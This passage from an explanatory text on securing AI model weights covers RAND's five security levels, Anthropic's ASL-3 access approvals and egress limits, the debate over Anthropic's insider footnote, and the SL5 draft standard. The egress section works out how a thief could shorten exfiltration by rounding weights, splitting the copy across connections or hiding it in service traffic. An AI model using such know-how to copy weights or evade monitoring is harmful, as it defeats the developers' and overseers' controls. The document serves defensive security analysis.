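Models have usage rights too. Jayaraman and colleagues used two models with different licenses. Mistral-7B has the Apache 2.0 license, which allows almost any use, while Llama-3.1-8B has Meta's own license, which has more conditions. The lender's fine-tuned assistant has to comply with the base model's license and with the rights over every document in its training data.

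Publishers can also set conditions on downloads. On Hugging Face, for example, a publisher can require people to log in, give their contact details and accept the terms before they get the files, which gives the publisher a record of who agreed to what. The download program then presents the user's access token. Canceling the token stops further downloads but doesn't affect files the user already has.

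Encryption protects a model file in storage or on its way to a customer. But to run the model, a program has to decrypt the weights into memory, where the machine's administrator can normally copy them unless confidential computing prevents it. In *LoREnc*, Ahn, Kwon and colleagues suggest moving the most important components of the weights into authorized adapters, so that the main file is of little use without one. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) presents a system that gives full answers only to users with the right key, and acknowledges that the system offers no protection against an authorized user or a thief with a stolen key.

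Some restrictions can be built into the weights. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) trains adapters to perform badly if someone merges them with others. This may discourage one forbidden use, but the user can still run the adapter alone for any purpose.

All these controls weaken once a user has readable weights, because the user's own computer then decides whether to apply them:

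| Control | Model on the lender's server | Readable weights on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing access | The server rejects the next request | The copy keeps working |
| End date | The server stops answering | The user can remove the check |
| Purpose | The lender can log and review requests | The lender sees no requests |
| Choice of adapter | The server chooses by the caller's rights | The user can load any adapter they have |
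| Withdrawn record | The lender replaces the model | The lender has to ask every user to delete it |

A license still applies after the download, but a publisher can sue someone who breaks it only after discovering the violation. A license may be enough for a business partner with a reputation to protect, but it is little use against an anonymous user.

The same problem can arise inside the lender. Separate adapters protect the hardship notes only while the inference server controls which one is loaded. If a marketing analyst can copy all ten adapters from storage to a laptop, she can load the hardship adapter herself. The lender should make the adapters readable only by the inference server's service account and restrict access to each file at least as tightly as access to the records it was trained on.

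## Limiting who can copy model weights

A competitor who copied the lender's ten adapters would get a useful product and some of the borrowers' secrets. The weights of the largest language models are worth far more, and governments are likely to try to steal them, as are competitors and criminals. The companies that train these models have begun to guard the weights more closely than the rest of their systems, partly to keep their own staff from copying them.

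### What a thief gets

Training a leading model takes a huge amount of computing and data, and many improvements in method. The weights combine the results of all three in one set of files. RAND (2024), a study by a US research institute, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

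The stolen copy also comes without the developer's safeguards. On the developer's own service, filters can block dangerous requests and staff can close abusive accounts. A thief can run the model without either restriction and train it further until it stops refusing requests. RAND, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral, says that a leading model has already leaked permanently at least once, and perhaps twice.

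Weights are easier to protect than some other secrets because their files are so large, up to terabytes for the biggest models. Most people who work with a model also need only its answers, which a program can give them without letting them copy the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It identified 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords, misconfigured storage and poisoned packages. Others have little to do with software, including bribery, getting a spy hired and an armed break-in. Attackers can combine them. The theft from LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch came out.

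The experts estimated how feasible each attack vector was for five kinds of attacker. RAND used these estimates to define five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, access logs, multi-factor login |
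| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through restricted software, approval by several people, two independent layers of defense |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on output built into hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
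| 5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A company can't make up for a gap in one category by spending more on another, since even a perfect firewall doesn't stop a bribed engineer from copying the weights. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

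The levels are based on expert judgment, and the experts agreed much more about the lower ones. Opinions on the higher levels ranged from believing that level 3 would stop everyone to believing that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Some experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. The table is therefore a good guide for a company that wants to stop criminals, but only an informed guess about how to stop a major intelligence agency. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable.

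### Asking for access at Anthropic

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls.

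An employee who needs access to the weights now goes through four steps:

1. The employee logs in with a physical security key, a small device that proves who they are.
2. They state why they need access.
3. A second person approves the request when it is made.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

This adds a time limit and a colleague's approval to least privilege. An attacker who steals an engineer's password cannot get access without the physical key, and one who steals both still has to persuade a colleague to approve the request. Because fewer people have access at any moment, the security team also has less to monitor.

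The procedure is weaker against an attacker who already controls the engineer's computer and waits for an approved session. It also fails if two employees collude or if the second person approves requests out of habit. RAND's level 3 therefore limits both who can access the weights and what they can do with them. Approved people should work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.

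Anthropic's other controls make it harder for an attacker to get that far. Employees' computers run only approved programs (allowlisting). Anthropic says this, together with monitoring software on the computers, blocks less sophisticated malware. Allowlisting would do less against a malicious pickle file, because the program that runs the attacker's commands may be an approved copy of Python.

For code that handles weights or security, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes and assigns critical files to particular teams. Every commit, or recorded change, needs a cryptographic signature. The signature shows whose key signed the change, but a reviewer still has to catch harmful changes. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, which saves time but gives the model some influence over the code that guards it.

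### How long a theft takes

Anthropic considers most of these controls standard practice at security-conscious companies, but describes one, the egress limit, as more experimental. An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network, which makes model weights slow to steal because the files are so large.

The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the transfer rate. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it at 100 megabits per second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days.

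A thief can shorten that time by shrinking the file first. Rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits reduces the file to a quarter of its size, though it usually makes the model somewhat worse. Copying the smaller file takes 23 days at 1 megabit per second. The thief has to do the rounding inside the protected network, which gives the defenders another chance to notice.

The thief can also split the file across several connections. If ten machines can read the weights and each has its own limit of 1 megabit per second, the thief can send a tenth of the file from each. The limit therefore has to apply to the total traffic leaving the network.

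Ordinary traffic is a harder problem, because the company can't set its limit on outgoing data below what that traffic needs without slowing its customers' answers. Suppose a service is writing 100,000 answers at once, each at 50 tokens per second, and a token takes up four bytes. The text alone comes to 100,000 × 50 × 4 = 20 million bytes, or 160 megabits, per second. A thief who disguised the weights as 5% of this traffic could send them out at 8 megabits per second.

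| Method of copying one terabyte of weights | Data sent | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One connection with a loose limit | 1,000 GB | 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| One connection with a tight limit | 1,000 GB | 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |
| The same, with rounded weights | 250 GB | 1 Mbit/s | 23 days |
| Ten connections | 1,000 GB | 10 Mbit/s | 9 days |
| Ten connections, with rounded weights | 250 GB | 10 Mbit/s | 2.3 days |
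| Hidden in 5% of a busy service's traffic | 1,000 GB | 8 Mbit/s | 12 days |
| The same, with rounded weights | 250 GB | 8 Mbit/s | 2.9 days |

Whether these times are long enough depends on how quickly somebody notices the attack. Anthropic's systems can block suspicious traffic after detecting unusual bandwidth use. But RAND notes that most of the advanced, persistent intrusions by state-backed groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and even 93 days is too short against an attacker who stays hidden that long.

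RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about rate limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. Both sides could be right about different systems. A store of weights for research needs to send little data outside, so its limit can be very low. A public service needs to restrict the machines that hold the weights to sending out only answers. Another program can then compare the amount of data leaving with the number of tokens the model produced. Images, downloads and software updates can go through machines that never hold the weights.

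The limit also has to cover every copy of the weights. Long training runs regularly save checkpoints so they can restart after a failure. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and finds that existing security standards don't sufficiently cover them. If a company backs up checkpoints to storage with a fast connection, a thief can copy them from there. The limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a copy on a disk.

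Anthropic calls its egress controls "preliminary" and expects that "over time" it will reach rates low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. It hasn't disclosed its limits, so outsiders can't do this calculation for Claude. Setting the limits has already helped by making the company find out how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic also sees them as preparation for moving its weights to a network with no outside connection, if necessary.

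The lender would gain much less from an egress limit. If its loan model takes up one gigabyte, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours under a limit of 1 megabit per second. The lender would do better to spend its time limiting access to the inference server's service account.

### Secrets that fit on one page

A developer's methods take even less data to record. A 4,000-character description of a new training technique would take about 0.03 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second, and an employee could also just remember the technique.

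On July 20, 2026, RAND published a separate study of this problem, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. A thief who learned two years' worth of such improvements could in principle train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing.

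Insights are harder to confine than weights because they are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors and point out that a few lines of code or a glance at a screen can reveal some insights. The people they consulted considered human and organizational weaknesses highly exploitable by attackers of every level. Insights can also leak without an attacker, as when a researcher says too much at a conference.

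The study proposes five levels of protection to match the earlier five. They add to the protection of weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. The main defense is compartmentalization, in which each person learns only the part of a project they need. The lower levels mostly require good ordinary security. The highest could restrict travel, remote work and conversation between colleagues.

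Restricting access to insights would probably hinder research more than restricting access to weights, because researchers can do most of their work without copying a model, but they need to discuss ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. They don't say which insights deserve protection, so a company has to weigh the loss from a leak against slower research.

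### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic's May 2025 standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. It covers attackers such as criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and employees. It excludes state programs that specifically target the company, as well as about ten other groups with similar resources.

A footnote limits the part about employees to "basic" insider risk, from people who have no access to systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insider risk, from people who have such access or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, introduced this exclusion in the same month that the company activated ASL-3. The standard therefore doesn't cover employees who are entitled to use the four-step approval process, though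 the process still makes theft harder for them. RAND's level 3 does cover insiders, so the two "level 3" labels don't mean the same thing.

In late 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude, an outside critic argued that the company was breaking its own standard. The argument went like this:

1. The standard promises protection against corporate espionage teams, without excluding those of any particular company.
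2. Claude appears to run in many ordinary data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could order an espionage team to take the weights. The team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and might be able to alter the access logs.
4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights from a running machine.
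5. Anthropic therefore isn't highly protected against a group that its standard covers.

The critic considered an attempt unlikely, with about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think it worth the risk within a year. The critic argued that a published commitment should hold as written, but did not call Anthropic reckless.

Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that ASL-3 protections applied without exception in every cloud environment, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. In its 2025 report, Anthropic requires outside hosts to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, audit logs and protection against insiders. But these controls are mainly useful against individual employees, and may not stop a hosting company whose leadership has ordered the theft of the weights.

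A second Anthropic employee replied that the scenario was outside the standard's scope. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorized access, including people at partner companies, so the executives in the critic's scenario would be sophisticated insiders. The critic answered that other readers had taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The employee then said he had meant people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and he wasn't sure why the footnote instead refers to access to "systems that process model weights".

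Under the footnote's wording, the exclusion might apply to thousands of people who can get to the machines. Under the employee's explanation, it applies to far fewer, so Anthropic has to be well protected against the many data-center workers and managers who don't have authorized access to the weights. He guessed, but wasn't certain, that these people would find it quite difficult to steal the weights, and said he would push for clearer wording.

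The remaining disagreement was about the hardware. Another participant pointed out that Amazon's staff have no way to log in to its Nitro servers and read customers' data. An outside security firm had reviewed this claim and found no gaps. The critic replied that this doesn't stop someone who can attack the hardware. A 2026 draft standard gives that reply some support, noting that the makers of commercial AI chips don't claim to protect against physical attacks.

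The critic's reading of the text was better, because the standard attaches its footnote to the words "internal employees" and lists corporate espionage teams separately. But proving a violation also requires evidence that a theft would probably succeed, and neither side had any. The standard's commitment also covers only "most" attackers, which could allow an exception as unusual as a cloud provider stealing from its own customer. The standard would be clearer if it specified whether hosts are in scope and what happens if their management is hostile.

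### Anthropic's promises since 2025

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy behind the standard (Anthropic, 2026). Under the old policy, the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. The new one separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

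Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. It also says that some future models would probably need security roughly equal to RAND's level 4, including models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons and models that could automate AI research. That level of security is a recommendation for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following alone. The company argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace.

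That argument has some merit, but it is weaker for security than for a pause in development, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make losing Anthropic's own weights any less dangerous. The stronger reason is that level 4 would slow a company's research while its rivals carried on as before.

The policy does add new plans. Anthropic intends to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by people and AI systems. It will also fund "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, and publish reports on its risks. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI welcomes the added transparency but notes that this transparency still relies largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI prefers an honest account of limits to promises that a company won't keep, though it worries that other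 developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

A newspaper report from December 4, 2026 allows a rough comparison with OpenAI. In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) writes that two unnamed people told the *Financial Times* that both companies were at or just below RAND's level 3, which would stop most criminals but not a capable state. Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, because an outsider can't easily tell how well an approval process or an egress limit works.

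However, Anthropic's own statements point to a similar rating. According to Faisal, the company's August risk report described both sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new attack methods as "out of scope", and said no leading developer was secure enough against them. Leaving out those state attackers would keep a company below level 4, and leaving out sophisticated insiders could put it slightly below level 3.

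### Building for level 5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security staff from AI companies and former government officials, wrote the draft that notes the limits of today's chips. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of the draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They want AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach RAND's level 5 within six months of deciding to do so. The standard is meant to defend against an operation equivalent to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion.

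Like the overlays that NIST is writing, the standard builds on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of controls. It keeps the text of each control it uses and adds instructions for AI. For example, NIST's control on dual authorization lets each organization decide which actions need two people. The standard emphasizes actions that involve the most capable models or their encryption keys, and requires at least one of the two people approving any operation on the weights to have the highest clearance.

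The design centers on "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that hold the weights. The network around them has no connection to the outside world. Only tested, signed code can run inside an enclave, so a researcher can't log in and try out commands. Experiments written by AI models run elsewhere on the isolated network. A physical limit on bandwidth is supposed to prevent theft of the weights even if every other defense fails. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks.

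This first version concentrates on measures that a company has to begin years in advance:

| Measure | What makes it slow |
|---|---|
| Windowless, radio-shielded buildings with double-door entrances | Builders have to include the shielding from the start |
| AI chips that protect their own memory, encrypt their connections and resist tampering | Chip makers need years to design these features |
| Five levels of staff vetting and monitoring | A company has to build up its own vetting program, and may need the government's help |
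| Inspected components from approved suppliers | The requirements also have to bind the suppliers' subcontractors |
| Training within the bandwidth limit | Training across several sites may need new methods |

Remote attestation is already available, but memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends partly on the server's main processor. Because a company can't order better chips after a threat appears, Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to work with chip makers while new chips are still being designed.

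Only staff with the highest clearance may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Anthropic's approval process, by contrast, requires only a second person's agreement. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can vet staff well enough to guard against a foreign intelligence service, because companies lack some of a government's legal powers and information.

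The bandwidth limit could also change how companies train models. Data centers that share one training run have to exchange large amounts of data, so such training may be impossible if long-distance connections can't be made safe. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites might instead exchange updates once a day on physical disks.

They acknowledge such uncertainties, and a first draft can't show that the design would stop the attacker it describes. But it does identify the decisions that can't wait. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a description of the project by its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that on the current path companies will automate AI research before they reach level 5.

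The design also fits only some uses of a model. A network with no outside connection can't serve the public, so the standard is mainly for a company that uses its best model internally to automate its own research. If the company also sells access to that model, it must keep another copy of the weights on machines that customers can reach. A thief would go after that copy, which the enclave doesn't protect.
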